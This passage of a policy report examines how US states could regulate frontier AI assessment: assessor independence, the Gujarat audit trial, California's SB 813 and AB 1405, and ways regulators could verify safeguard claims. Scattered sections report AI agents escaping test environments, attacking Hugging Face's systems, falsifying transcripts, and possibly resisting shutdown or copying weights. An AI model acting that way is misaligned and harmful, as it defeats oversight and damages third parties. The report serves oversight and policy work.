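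Several critics of the order would still let the government block a model. Anthropic itself supports that power if it comes with a fair and transparent process set out in statute. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) wants Congress to consider a temporary power with mandatory disclosure and review by the courts. It warns that an administration acting in secret could hold back one company's model while approving a rival's. The Atlantic Council's proposal is more specific:

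- The Commerce Department would publish its criteria for restricting a model, including what separates a fixable bug from a national emergency, and Congress would then write them into statute.
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests frontier models, would have to make a written finding before the Commerce Department could restrict a model.
- Emergency orders would expire after 30 days unless officials renewed them with new evidence.

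Opponents of mandatory assessment see the episode as a warning about how officials use discretion. But it also weakens the idea that leaving assessment out of the law keeps the government from blocking models, because officials blocked one in June without a law on AI assessment, a published expert finding or a limit to measure the model against.

### Elected bodies and experts

One argument against letting assessors declare a risk acceptable is that the choice is political. Accepting the risk means exposing people to a small chance of mass death in exchange for benefits such as better medicine and economic growth, and expertise in virology or machine learning doesn't qualify anyone to make that choice for the public. Developers are even less entitled to make it, because they receive much of the benefit. ARI and California's agency would both leave the standard to the government.

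Supporters of expert assessment can accept that elected officials should set the limit on risk, with experts estimating the risk and how uncertain it is. Nuclear regulation roughly follows this pattern. Congress required "adequate protection" of public health and safety. Commissioners appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate adopted numerical targets, and engineers estimate whether each plant meets them. Congress did not choose the figure of one damaged core per 10,000 years, but it can overrule the commissioners who did.

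Estimating risk can't be fully separated from deciding how much is acceptable, because the estimate also involves choices. Suppose a legislature set a limit of 0.1 successful attacks a year, and an assessor reported a range of 0.04 to 0.2. The model would meet the limit at the low end of the range but not at the high end. Choosing which end counts means deciding how cautious to be, so the law should specify which one. It could require the top of the range to fall below the limit, which would also give developers a reason to pay for better measurement.

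Legislators would also have to decide whether the limit applies to each model or to all of them together. If ten developers each released a model expected to cause 0.04 successful attacks a year, every model would comply, but the public would face 0.4 attacks a year, or one every two and a half years on average. A similar problem arises when developers argue that a new model adds little risk because others can already do the same things. That may be true of each release, but if each one only has to be about as safe as the last, the limit can rise over time without anyone having decided to raise it.

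## Whether assessors can be independent and numerous enough

Once a state has set a limit on risk, it needs people who can check whether developers stay within it and who will report their findings honestly. Few people know enough to do this. Many of those who do have worked for the developers or depend on them for access to models, so strict independence rules would leave even fewer assessors.

### Who could do the work

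Andrew Freedman estimates that a few dozen organisations worldwide evaluate AI, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). He runs Fathom, a non-profit that has campaigned for independent verification organizations (IVOs), the assessors California plans to designate.

The Big Four accounting firms have far more people, about 1.5 million in total. They know compliance work well but have little experience with frontier models. James and Chase Malackowski argue in The Korea Times that the firms will be able to hire technical staff but will struggle to fit that expertise into a method that meets auditing standards. Both helped found an AI assurance company, so they have a commercial interest here.

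Specialist groups such as METR and SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' abilities in biology, have the expertise but usually test models rather than audit compliance. Many also have research relationships with developers. The Malackowskis overstate the law when they write that Illinois forbids its auditors to have such relationships. The Act bars a shared financial interest, and an unpaid research project may not count as one.

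Government institutes don't need developers' money. The largest, the UK AI Security Institute, said in 2025 that it had more than 100 technical staff. But it tests models under voluntary agreements, so developers can limit what it sees. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of such institutes, published a guide for new assessors in July. It covers existing automated tests, such as multiple-choice questions, because newcomers will probably run those first. These tests are useful, but judging whether a safety plan works takes much more.

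Demand for outside assessment could bring more people into the field. A commentary in Fortune (2026) notes that most expertise in frontier AI safety is inside the developers, and argues that the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would create a market for outside verification. Industries have built inspection bodies before. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) describes how more than 20 business owners founded an association to inspect and insure boilers after a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865. The association grew into the safety inspection organisation TÜV.

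METR's study of research speed at Anthropic allows a rough estimate of how many assessors a law would need. Four researchers spent 11 weeks, or about one person's working year, answering one question about one company. If a law required work of that depth every year at ten developers on four subjects (weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and the security of model weights), it would take about 40 full-time researchers, which a few dozen organisations could probably supply. If the law required the same work for every major model, and each developer released four a year, it would take about 160, and assessors would have to outbid the developers for many of them.

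Assessors currently lack time more than they lack people. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to evaluate its Astra model before release. SecureBio cut the scope of its work and ended up with four, NPR reports. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluation groups have adopted, says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, says outsiders often get only 10 to 14 days' notice. Training more assessors would not help, because the developer sets the schedule.

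### Pressure to keep developers' goodwill

Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who was behind both of California's new laws on AI assessors, says evaluators tell her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in" (Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*). Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors feel "soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that they can keep working with them, according to CalMatters.

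METR faces this pressure even though it takes no payment from AI companies. It needs their permission to study unreleased models, and it uses their products without paying for all the computing. METR has disclosed that this gives it an incentive to stay on cordial terms with them. It has also disclosed that it shares a research centre with some developers' staff, and that some people on the project in question had close personal relationships with AI company employees.

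METR still published its harsh review of Anthropic's case for low misalignment risk, so the pressure has not silenced it. But outsiders can't see which criticisms an evaluator softened or left out.

Some of these ties are hard to avoid. Robin Bloomfield, who founded the British safety consultancy Adelard and has worked on nuclear safety, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have encountered the developers during their careers. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) notes that Miles Brundage, who leads the audit institute AVERI, used to run policy research at OpenAI.

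Other ties are easier to avoid. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. The previous December, Anthropic (2025) had announced a partnership with Accenture that included a joint business group and training on Claude for about 30,000 Accenture staff. The partnership is probably worth much more to Accenture than the evaluation work, so a harsh finding could be expensive for the firm. NPR found that the companies' press releases about the evaluation did not mention the potential conflict.

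That month more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter asking for standards. They want companies to use evaluators who keep full editorial control over their reports and who disclose and address their conflicts of interest. They also suggest that each developer give several evaluation groups the same access as its own safety staff. A developer that dropped one group for being too critical would then still be evaluated by the others.

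The Canadian government likewise proposes that evaluators disclose potential conflicts of interest (ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*). Disclosure lets readers discount a report they have reason to distrust, but the evaluator is still under the same pressure when writing it.

### A randomised trial in Gujarat

The best evidence on how payment and selection affect auditors comes from a two-year trial with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, India, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Since 1996, factories there with high potential to pollute had needed an outside audit every year. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times, measured the pollution and sent the regulator a report.

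The system's rules already included several of the safeguards now proposed for AI. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could decertify auditors who filed inaccurate reports. A firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But people did not trust the reports. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the trial, cost around 40,000. The researchers inferred that auditors often skipped some measurements.

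The trial covered 473 plants. The researchers randomly assigned about half of them to a new system with four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
2. A central fund paid every auditor the same fee of 45,000 rupees, which covered the cost of the work and a small profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges rechecked a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
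4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the rechecks. The least accurate quarter earned 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half earned 52,500.

The other plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors. Near the end, the researchers secretly rechecked a sample of those plants too, to compare the two systems.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, often just within it. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to do this, which would bring the rate down to about 6%. The difference held up when the researchers compared audits by the same firm working under both systems at the same time, so it was not simply due to picking more honest firms.

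The researchers also measured emissions at plants in both groups about six months after the last audits. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system, and the dirtiest plants had made the largest cuts. The researchers think those plants cut the most because they expected the regulator to receive accurate reports, and it saved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

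The trial is a warning about any system that certifies assessors and then lets developers choose among them. Illinois forbids a developer to tie its auditor's fee to the findings, but a developer that dislikes the report can hire a different auditor the next year. Gujarat's auditors had the same reason to be lenient, and they were lenient even though they could lose their certificates.

The comparison between AI and pollution is limited. An engineer can measure sulphur dioxide with standard equipment, and a colleague can repeat the measurement ten days later. Rechecking an assessment of residual AI risk is less informative, because two assessors may disagree without either being biased. Rechecks would work better on narrower questions, such as what share of a fixed set of attacks the safeguards stopped.

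Money is only part of the problem in AI. A pooled fee would do little for METR, which already takes no fees. To be free of the pressure its staff describe, METR would need a legal right to enter a developer's offices and examine its models, even if the developer disliked METR's last report.

The effect on pollution may be the hardest to reproduce, because plants in Gujarat cleaned up when they expected penalties. Under current state laws, a developer could receive an honest report that its safeguards were weak and face no penalty for the weakness itself.

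### Enron's auditor and Boeing's certifiers

Arthur Andersen was one of the five largest accounting firms when its client Enron, an American energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001 after years of accounting fraud. The year before, Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing Enron and $27 million for other services, including consulting. Koivula and Tlaie write that Andersen ignored signs of fraud to avoid upsetting a valuable client. The consulting income gave Andersen more to lose, but the audit fee alone would have been a strong reason to keep Enron happy.

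Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The act created an oversight board that decides who may audit public companies, inspects the auditors' work and can fine them. The act also limited the consulting that a firm can sell to companies it audits, and made members of an audit team wait a year before taking a top finance job at the client. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission favored making companies change audit firms periodically, but Congress did not require it. Public companies still choose and pay their auditors. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no reform in any industry that had fundamentally changed outside auditors' incentives.

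Reputation is a stronger safeguard when the people who read the reports, rather than the companies under review, choose the auditor. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* treats Andersen's collapse in 2002 as evidence that auditors have reputations to protect, but Andersen had one to protect when it approved Enron's accounts. An auditor can also gain business from a reputation for leniency, as the Gujarat researchers point out.

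Boeing's 737 MAX shows a separate danger of using reviewers who work for the company. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had too few staff to do all its certification work, so about 1,500 Boeing employees did some of it, overseen by a few dozen FAA staff. In a 2016 Boeing survey that congressional investigators later obtained, 39% of the Boeing employees doing this work said they had perceived undue pressure.

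During development, Boeing made the MAX's new flight control software much more powerful. Key FAA certification engineers later told government investigators that they had not known about the change. In 2020, after the two crashes, Congress required the FAA to approve the individual company employees who do certification work on its behalf and made it illegal for managers to interfere with them.

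Accenture's evaluators at Anthropic have a separate employer, so they are more independent than Boeing's certifiers were. But they would work every day among people whose projects they might have to criticise. The FAA's experience also suggests that, however honest the assessors are, a state needs enough experts of its own to notice when a company changes something important and the assessors don't mention it.

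### California's rules for assessors

California is the first state to regulate who may audit AI systems, according to Mondaq. Governor Newsom signed the two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, on September 9, 2026.

SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to designate IVOs (text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026). An applicant must submit its qualifications and the tests and methods it proposes to use. The agency must consider whether the applicant has enough expertise, manages its conflicts of interest and is free from the control of the companies it assesses. Those companies may pay the IVO at reasonable market rates, but the payment can't depend on the findings. The agency can suspend or end a designation for reasons such as a conflict of interest or a lapse in cybersecurity. Each IVO must report every year on its methods and any relevant changes in its funding.

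An earlier version would have created a state commission to write minimum and advanced standards for assessing AI systems, according to the California Assembly. The final law drops the commission and requires the agency to consider existing standards and consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

SB 813 explicitly does not require any developer to hire an IVO or undergo an audit. The law does offer one possible benefit for being audited. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, the defendant's audit under a standard identified through the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Mondaq says the exact meaning is unclear, but that courts might count an audit in the company's favour.

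The clause mentions that an audit took place but not its result. Suppose Birch, the invented developer with the vague plan, chose the most lenient IVO it could find and was later sued. Birch could point to the audit as evidence of care, the victims' lawyers could reply that it was superficial, and the court would have to decide how much weight to give it. A developer would therefore have some reason to get an audit, but less reason to choose a demanding one.

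AB 1405 applies to a wider group of auditors. From 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering. The term means an audit of the controls a company needs in order to comply with state law. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reproduces the rules on independence:

- An auditor may not audit a company if they have a financial, business, employment or other relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair the auditor's independence. Reasonable pay for the audit does not count.
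- Auditors may not evaluate their own work.
- A person may not seek or accept a job with the company while auditing it.
- A person who worked for the company in the past 12 months, in a role with material responsibility for the subject of the audit, may not take part.

An earlier version also barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit, but legislators dropped that rule.

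The auditor must describe the limits of the audit in the report, including any important gaps in access. This could show how limited a four-day evaluation was, but the report goes to the company, and the law does not require anyone to publish it. Licensed accountants can meet the independence and reporting rules by following their profession's standards, and California's accountancy board investigates complaints about them.

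On September 18 the Governor of California ordered the agency to do its part of the work sooner:

| Step | Deadline in the law | Deadline in the order |
|---|---|---|
| Publish criteria and procedures for designating IVOs | January 1, 2028 | May 1, 2027 |
| Open the registry and start registering auditors | January 1, 2029 | December 1, 2027 |
| Ban on unregistered audits begins | January 1, 2029 | No change |

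The agency estimated that an earlier, simpler version of the registry would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025).

AB 1405's registration rules would cover an audit of whether a developer follows its safety plan, because SB 53 requires developers to follow their plans. The rules probably wouldn't cover an expert assessment of whether the plan works, the kind of review that depends most on the assessor's judgement, because no California law yet requires a plan to work.

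If they did, the agency would have to decide which existing relationships disqualify an assessor. Accenture's business partnership with Anthropic looks like a clear case. The free computing METR receives and its staff's friendships with developers' employees are harder to classify. A strict reading of the rule could exclude METR, which has done the most probing reviews so far.

### Comparing the remedies

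| Remedy | What it changes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| State licensing | Sets a minimum level of competence and lets the state remove bad assessors | Gujarat's certified auditors still filed false reports |
| State assignment of assessors | Developers can no longer shop for a lenient assessor | The state must know which assessors suit which developer |
| Pooled fees | Developers no longer pay their own assessor | Assessors still depend on developers for access |
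| Cooling-off periods | Assessors have less reason to please a future employer | Could discourage scarce specialists from becoming assessors |
| Rechecks | Assessors risk exposure if they distort a result | Hard to apply to broad judgements about residual risk |

Licensing has the most political momentum. California will designate IVOs, and Virginia's legislature has ordered a study of licensing and may consider a bill in early 2027. Licensing is worth having because the Illinois law lets developers decide which assessors are competent, but licensing alone would not change the incentives.

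Assigning assessors to companies and paying them from pooled fees would change their incentives. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, told Jefferson Public Radio that AI audits could repeat the mistakes of the bond-rating business, in which bond sellers could shop for a favourable rating before the 2008 financial crisis. She wants companies and governments to pay evaluators from a common fund, an idea Anthropic has endorsed.

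A fund for assessments could be small. If ten developers each needed a $1 million assessment every year and rechecks added 20%, the fund would need $12 million a year. Each developer would pay $1.2 million, or at most 0.24% of its yearly revenue.

The Gujarat researchers could not measure the effect of each part of their system, but they argue that the parts depend on each other. A plant could still bribe its assigned auditor if nobody rechecked the work, and an auditor without a fixed fee that covers the cost of the work has reason to cut corners. This matters in California, where Newsom's advisers have recommended that the state consider assigning assessors. CalMatters reports that they would also put a surcharge on the fees AI companies pay to assessors, which implies that the companies would keep paying them. If each company could also negotiate the fee, it could push it so low that its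 assessor could afford only a superficial review.

Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology worries that organisations assessed only because the law requires it tend to do the minimum, and that assessors then find it harder to persuade them to make deeper changes. Gujarat's old system fits his description, since the audits were compulsory and largely a formality. But pollution fell under the new system, which was also compulsory.

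Cooling-off periods involve the most difficult trade-off. An assessor who hopes to work for a developer next year has a reason to assess it leniently now. But a specialist who could earn far more at an AI company may refuse to become an assessor if the job bars them from working at one for a year. The rule that California dropped would have applied only to companies the person had audited. That seems a reasonable compromise, because a specialist who had assessed Alder could still work for Birch.

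Assessors' shares in developers may threaten their independence more than the prospect of future jobs. Many potential assessors used to work for developers, and Koivula and Tlaie note that former employees often can't sell their shares for some time. A former employee could wait out California's 12-month period and still own a large stake. The ban on financial relationships should cover this if the agency applies it to individual members of an audit team as well as to their firm.

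Rechecks make dishonesty riskier without excluding anyone from the field. If the state rechecked a random 20% of assessments, an assessor who distorted one result a year would have about a 67% chance of having a distorted result rechecked within five years. But rechecks would also take up experts' time. If a yearly review of ten developers needed 40 researchers, repeating a fifth of the work would need eight more who had not worked on the original reviews.

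## How regulators could verify plans and reviews

A regulator has to decide whether to believe both a developer's safety plan and an assessor's report, and it will rarely have the staff to repeat all the work behind them.

In the first invented example, the developer's staff wrote 1,000 plainly worded misuse requests, and the company claimed that its safeguards stop 98% of attackers. A regulator could check that claim, and an assessor's approval of it, in eight steps:

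1. Obtain the records behind the claim, without redactions.
2. Compare the plan with the test logs and with the decisions that managers made.
3. Rerun a sample of the developer's tests.
4. Run new tests that the developer hasn't seen.
5. Compare the developer's past risk estimates with later incidents.
6. Interview staff and follow up whistleblowers' reports.
7. Recheck a sample of the assessor's work.
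8. Penalise false statements.

No American state agency has the powers and staff to do all of this yet.

### Records and decisions

A regulator needs the full records partly because a developer can choose which results to publish. Suppose its safeguards let 4% of harmful requests through. A set of 300 requests would then have only about a 4% chance of showing six or fewer failures, in line with the 98% claim. But if staff ran 20 different sets, the chance that at least one looked that good would be about 58%. The company could publish that set, and an assessor who reran it might well get the same result. So the regulator should ask for every run, including abandoned ones.

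The records regulators would need to verify plans and reviews may not exist. LaRoche (2026) points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that state laws make developers report incidents but don't specify what investigation must follow or what evidence developers must keep. Under the Illinois General Assembly's Act, an incident report needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and "a short and plain statement". The developer must keep the unredacted audit report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years, but the Act has no similar rule for the test logs that the auditor read.

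A state could fix this cheaply by requiring developers to keep the logs and file a cryptographic fingerprint of each one, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. The logs would stay on the developer's premises, and the regulator could confirm years later that nobody had altered them. The fingerprint wouldn't prove that a log was accurate to begin with, which matters because investigators have caught AI agents falsifying transcripts.

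The regulator can then compare what staff advised with what managers decided. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI admitted that it had not monitored them in ways its researchers considered important, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). Someone who compared the researchers' advice with the company's decisions might have found that disagreement before the attack. A compliance audit would have missed it if the safety plan did not require the monitoring.

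California Assembly staff noted that SB 53 sets no particular standards for these disclosures, so developers also describe their results in different ways. One company might report that it blocked 98% of requests, and another that it stopped 98% of people. New York's AI office can require additional reporting, so it could probably make developers disclose how many attempts they made, who wrote them, how many got through, and how many other sets of tests their staff ran.

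### The arithmetic of a 98% claim

Suppose a developer claims that its model's safeguards fail to stop 2% of harmful requests. The regulator sends the model 300 harmful requests, and 6 get through. That 2% failure rate matches the claim, but chance could have made it higher or lower than the true rate. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true rates that fit the result, runs from about 0.7% to 4.3%.

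The first example assumed that 200 people a year attempt an attack and that 1% of those who get through succeed. If the same failure rates applied to people, the model would lead to between 0.014 and 0.086 successful attacks a year, or one every 12 to 70 years.

If none of the 300 requests got through, the regulator could rule out a failure rate above about 1%, but couldn't conclude that the rate was zero. Safeguards that failed 1% of the time would block all 300 independent attempts only about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). When every attempt is blocked, dividing three by the number of attempts gives the approximate upper limit, so 3,000 blocked attempts would rule out a rate above about 0.1%.

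Narrowing the range around 2% to between 1.5% and 2.5% would take about 3,000 requests, but far fewer can reveal a large error. If the safeguards stop only 90% of requests like those attackers send, 300 such requests should produce about 30 failures, and the chance of seeing six or fewer is below one in ten million.

Even 50 requests would be a decent screening test. If the regulator challenged the claim whenever four or more got through, it would catch safeguards that block only 90% of requests three times out of four, and wrongly challenge a true 98% figure about 2% of the time. An office with a handful of staff could run this test on every major model.

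All this works only if the requests resemble the ones attackers send. If the regulator reran the developer's own plainly worded requests, it would get about 98% again and confirm only that the result wasn't made up. It needs new requests, perhaps based on tricks that outsiders have recently reported, and it needs to keep them secret so that the developer can't tune its safeguards to them.

### Attackers who adapt

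The confidence interval also assumes that the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the chance of success in another. That assumption doesn't hold when people are trying to get past safeguards.

A refused attacker can try again. If each request had an independent 2% chance of getting past the safeguards, someone who sent 35 different requests would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.98^35 ≈ 0.51). Safeguards that stop 98% of requests might therefore stop only about half of the people who try that many times, unless the developer notices the pattern and bans the account. Attackers also learn from refusals, so their later attempts are likely to be better than their first.

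Attackers also share methods that work. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that someone posts a trick that lets all 200 attackers through. On average, that would let through 20 more people a year and add 0.2 successful attacks, five times the developer's claimed risk. The regulator's 300 requests would not measure this danger if nobody had discovered the trick when the regulator ran them.

The regulator's own sample can have the same problem. If its staff took ten tricks and wrote 30 versions of each, each set of 30 might succeed or fail together. The sample would then be closer to ten independent attempts than to 300, and if none of the ten succeeded, the regulator could rule out only a success rate above about 26%.

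A better test is to pay skilled teams to break the safeguards and record how long they need. If a team finds a reliable way through in two days, the regulator knows the safeguards can be broken in that time. A failed attempt is weaker evidence. Even if five teams each spent a month and all failed, the regulator could rule out only that more than about 45% of such teams would succeed. It should report the result as "five teams failed in a month", not as a percentage.

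Other claims are easier to test. Under the November recommendations in California, each company would need a tested plan for shutting down its models. Wiblin says companies would have to look for ways a shutdown could fail, such as the model resisting or copying its weights elsewhere, or outsiders getting hold of the controls. A regulator could order a shutdown drill, watch it and time it.

### Comparing estimates with incidents

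A developer whose true rate is 0.04 successful attacks a year has about a 67% chance of seeing none in a decade. At a rate of 0.1, the chance is still about 37%. Regulators can therefore infer little from the absence of a catastrophe about whether either company estimated its risk well.

Smaller events happen often enough to test developers' forecasts. A regulator could ask each developer to forecast how many agents will escape their test environments in the next year, or how many working jailbreaks outsiders will report, and then compare the forecasts with what happened. If a company expected one escape and had five, its forecast was probably too low, since bad luck alone would produce that many less than 1% of the time. Over several years, the regulator would learn which companies' estimates to trust. None of the state laws requires such forecasts.

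Regulators also need complete incident reports to make the comparison. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16 and said the company had admitted to his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. KPBS reports that this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly. OpenAI responded that the lawsuit "appears to single out" the company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

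Companies probably didn't have to report many of those 80 cases to California's Office of Emergency Services, because the law counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. Voluntary disclosure has also been slow. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* notes that AI firms often disclosed such events weeks or months later, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them.

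The November recommendations would make developers report any loss of control, whether or not it hurt anyone. This may be the single most useful change for a regulator checking risk estimates. But companies might stop looking for incidents that they would have to report. A regulator could discourage that by considering an inspection when a developer reports nothing while its competitors report dozens.

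### What insiders can see

Auditors read company records, but employees may also know which tests staff abandoned, whose concerns were missing from the minutes, and whether a manager set a rushed deadline. An assessor who sampled Anthropic's evaluation runs at random would probably have missed the break-ins, but a tip naming the faulty test environment would have led her to them.

So far there is little evidence about how often employees use the new channels. From January 2027, California's attorney general must publish yearly summaries of whistleblower reports, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. The first summary may be hard to interpret because a low count could mean that companies are behaving well or that employees are afraid to report. California alleges that OpenAI discouraged employees from speaking up about safety.

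The best-known recent warning from an insider was a social media post by Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left Anthropic. He wrote that the people who develop AI sincerely think it could wipe out humanity before 2030, as Los Angeles Times' *Newsom creates panel on AI safety regulation, suggests possible ‘kill switch’* (2026) reported. Politicians paid attention, but a regulator can't do much with a general warning. It needs a specific statement it can check, such as the date a classifier stopped working.

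Contractors' employees may be well placed to make that kind of statement, but California's special protections don't cover them. Anthropic's faulty test environment, for example, belonged to an outside firm, Irregular. If an Irregular engineer had noticed the live internet connection and reported it to the state, those protections would not have applied.

Former employees can no longer be fired, but they may have signed confidentiality agreements or still own shares in the company. The Illinois Act bars contracts that stop covered employees from reporting, but former employees may not be covered. CalMatters reported that California's advisers recommended extending that state's protections to contractors and former employees.

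Illinois also lets covered employees report through the attorney general's Workplace Rights Hotline. Hotline staff will need a quick way to reach a technical expert, because a caller who says that the evaluation sandbox had outbound access may be describing a serious danger that a labour lawyer would not recognise.

Interviews can protect whistleblowers as well as inform the regulator. If inspectors choose 20 staff at random and ask them all the same questions, a manager can't easily work out who raised a concern. But a tip can be mistaken or malicious, and the company deserves a chance to respond. The regulator should use tips to decide where to look, and base any penalty on what it finds there.

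### Checking assessors and punishing false statements

Suppose an assessor reports that 6 of 300 attempts got past the safeguards, and a second team finds that 15 of 300 did. Two equally careful teams would differ by at least this much by chance about one time in twenty. If the regulator rechecked ten careful assessors, it would have about a 40% chance of at least one such false alarm. A single discrepancy should therefore lead to another recheck, and an assessor should lose its licence only for a pattern of them.

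Disagreement about broader judgements is harder to score, so the second team should first find out why it disagrees. The first team may never have seen some of the records available to the second, or it may have committed misconduct by claiming to have taken a step it skipped.

Brundage and colleagues would give much of this work to an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit modelled on the board that Congress created to oversee accounting firms after the Enron scandal. It could revoke an assessor's accreditation, and the government would have the final say over its standards. A separate body could pay more than a state agency and serve several states at once. But it would need its own protection from the companies' influence, since it would probably hire from the same small pool of experts.

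The recheck can also make the ban on false statements useful when the developer's original figure was an honest mistake, which the ban doesn't cover. Once the regulator sends evidence that the true figure is closer to 90%, the developer can't reasonably keep publishing 98% without answering that evidence.

The penalties are small. California's maximum is $1 million, so a company that thought the state had a one in ten chance of catching a false statement would expect to pay at most $100,000. That might be too little to affect an executive's decision about whether to delay a release.

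Bonta's lawsuit relies on older laws. It accuses OpenAI of violating consumer protection law and creating a public nuisance, and it asks for a court order as well as money. The state says OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards. It also calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" given how the company tested its models, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). A court order to test safely would matter far more to OpenAI than a $1 million fine. A court may take years to rule on these allegations.

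### What regulators can do now

Most of the bodies that might carry out these checks have either the legal power to demand evidence or the staff to understand it.

| Body | What it can obtain | Can it test a model? | Known staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Office of Emergency Services | Incident reports and summaries of internal-use assessments | No right to | 2 positions proposed for SB 53 |
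| New York's office in the Department of Financial Services | Same, plus any further reporting its rules require | No right to | First full-time hire announced in 2026 |
| Illinois Emergency Management Agency | Same as California, plus redacted audit reports | No right to | No figure announced |
| EU AI Office | Any documents it needs to check compliance | Yes, itself or through appointed experts | More than 125 in 2025, across all its work |
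| UK AI Security Institute | What developers agree to share | Yes, by voluntary agreement | More than 100 technical staff in 2025 |
| US federal testing programme | What developers agree to share | Yes, by voluntary agreement | No figure announced |

California's governor proposed giving the Office of Emergency Services $618,000 a year to set up channels for receiving incident reports and risk summaries, according to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026). The proposal also gave the state's Department of Justice eight positions and $2.2 million to implement the law. In March, the committee's staff recommended leaving both decisions open.

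If ten developers each filed a summary every three months, the office would receive 40 a year. Two people could read them all and ask sensible questions, but they could not rerun tests or visit laboratories. More of California's technical capacity may end up with Attorney General Bonta, whose office announced plans in 2025 to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025).

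Attorneys general can also use investigative powers that don't depend on a frontier AI law. In August 2026 the Alabama Attorney General (2026) issued a subpoena to OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. Subpoenas are powerful, but officials usually issue them only after something has gone wrong. In this case, the agents had already broken into other organisations' systems.

The Carnegie Endowment says SB 53 empowers the government to verify developers' claims. That description is generous, given how little the law lets officials demand. Carnegie itself says California will need to strengthen outside assessment and ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. It stresses that early decisions about implementation, such as how detailed safety plans must be and how to triage incident reports, will shape the state's approach for years.

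The regulator can recruit people with the right expertise, but it competes for them with the companies it oversees. Of the people who worked on the Carnegie report, Michael Chen has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, Tino Cuéllar has gone to Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised on it, has gone to OpenAI.

The EU has the strongest legal position of the six. The UK institute has skilled testers but no power to require access. American states could combine legal access with testing skill by giving licensed assessors a right to enter and having a public institute check the assessors' methods. California's recommendations would provide the right to enter.

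### Timing, cost and secrecy

Companies release models far more often than once a year. A developer that released one every eight weeks would put out six or seven between yearly reviews, each possibly with new abilities and different safeguards. Brundage and colleagues warn that an assessment can become misleading "within days or weeks".

They propose that assessors examine a company's governance and safety culture periodically, because these change slowly. A new release or a serious incident would trigger an extra review, and automated tools would monitor changes in how the public product behaves. Assessors would state the assumptions behind each verdict, and the verdict would lapse if any of them stopped being true. For example, an approval might hold only while the classifiers cover all outside traffic and the model has no new tools. The developer would then know in advance which changes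 require another review.

Assessors who work inside the company could respond faster still. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", according to Engadget's *California governor wants to implement a kill switch for frontier AI models*. Wiblin reports that OpenAI's chief executive has also called for embedded evaluators. On-site assessors could read test results as they arrive, so a review need not add weeks to a release. But they might grow too close to the company's staff, which is a reason to rotate them and have someone off-site recheck their work.

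The cost to regulators is a weak objection to verifying plans and reviews. The two California proposals would together cost about $2.8 million a year. Ten large developers splitting that evenly would each owe about $280,000, less than 0.06% of the minimum revenue that qualifies a developer as large. New York and Illinois charge developers for administration, but California proposed to use its general fund, so AI oversight there would compete with other state spending. The demand on companies' staff time is a more serious concern. The people who can explain a safety test to an inspector are often the people running the next one, so regulators should ask for existing records before new reports.

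The strongest objection is that a full account of how to get past a safeguard would help an attacker, and a small state office that kept such accounts from every developer would be an attractive target for foreign spies. Public-records law is a smaller problem because the California Legislature exempted incident reports, risk summaries and employee reports from disclosure. Illinois also limits access to internal-use reports to officials with a specific need to know.

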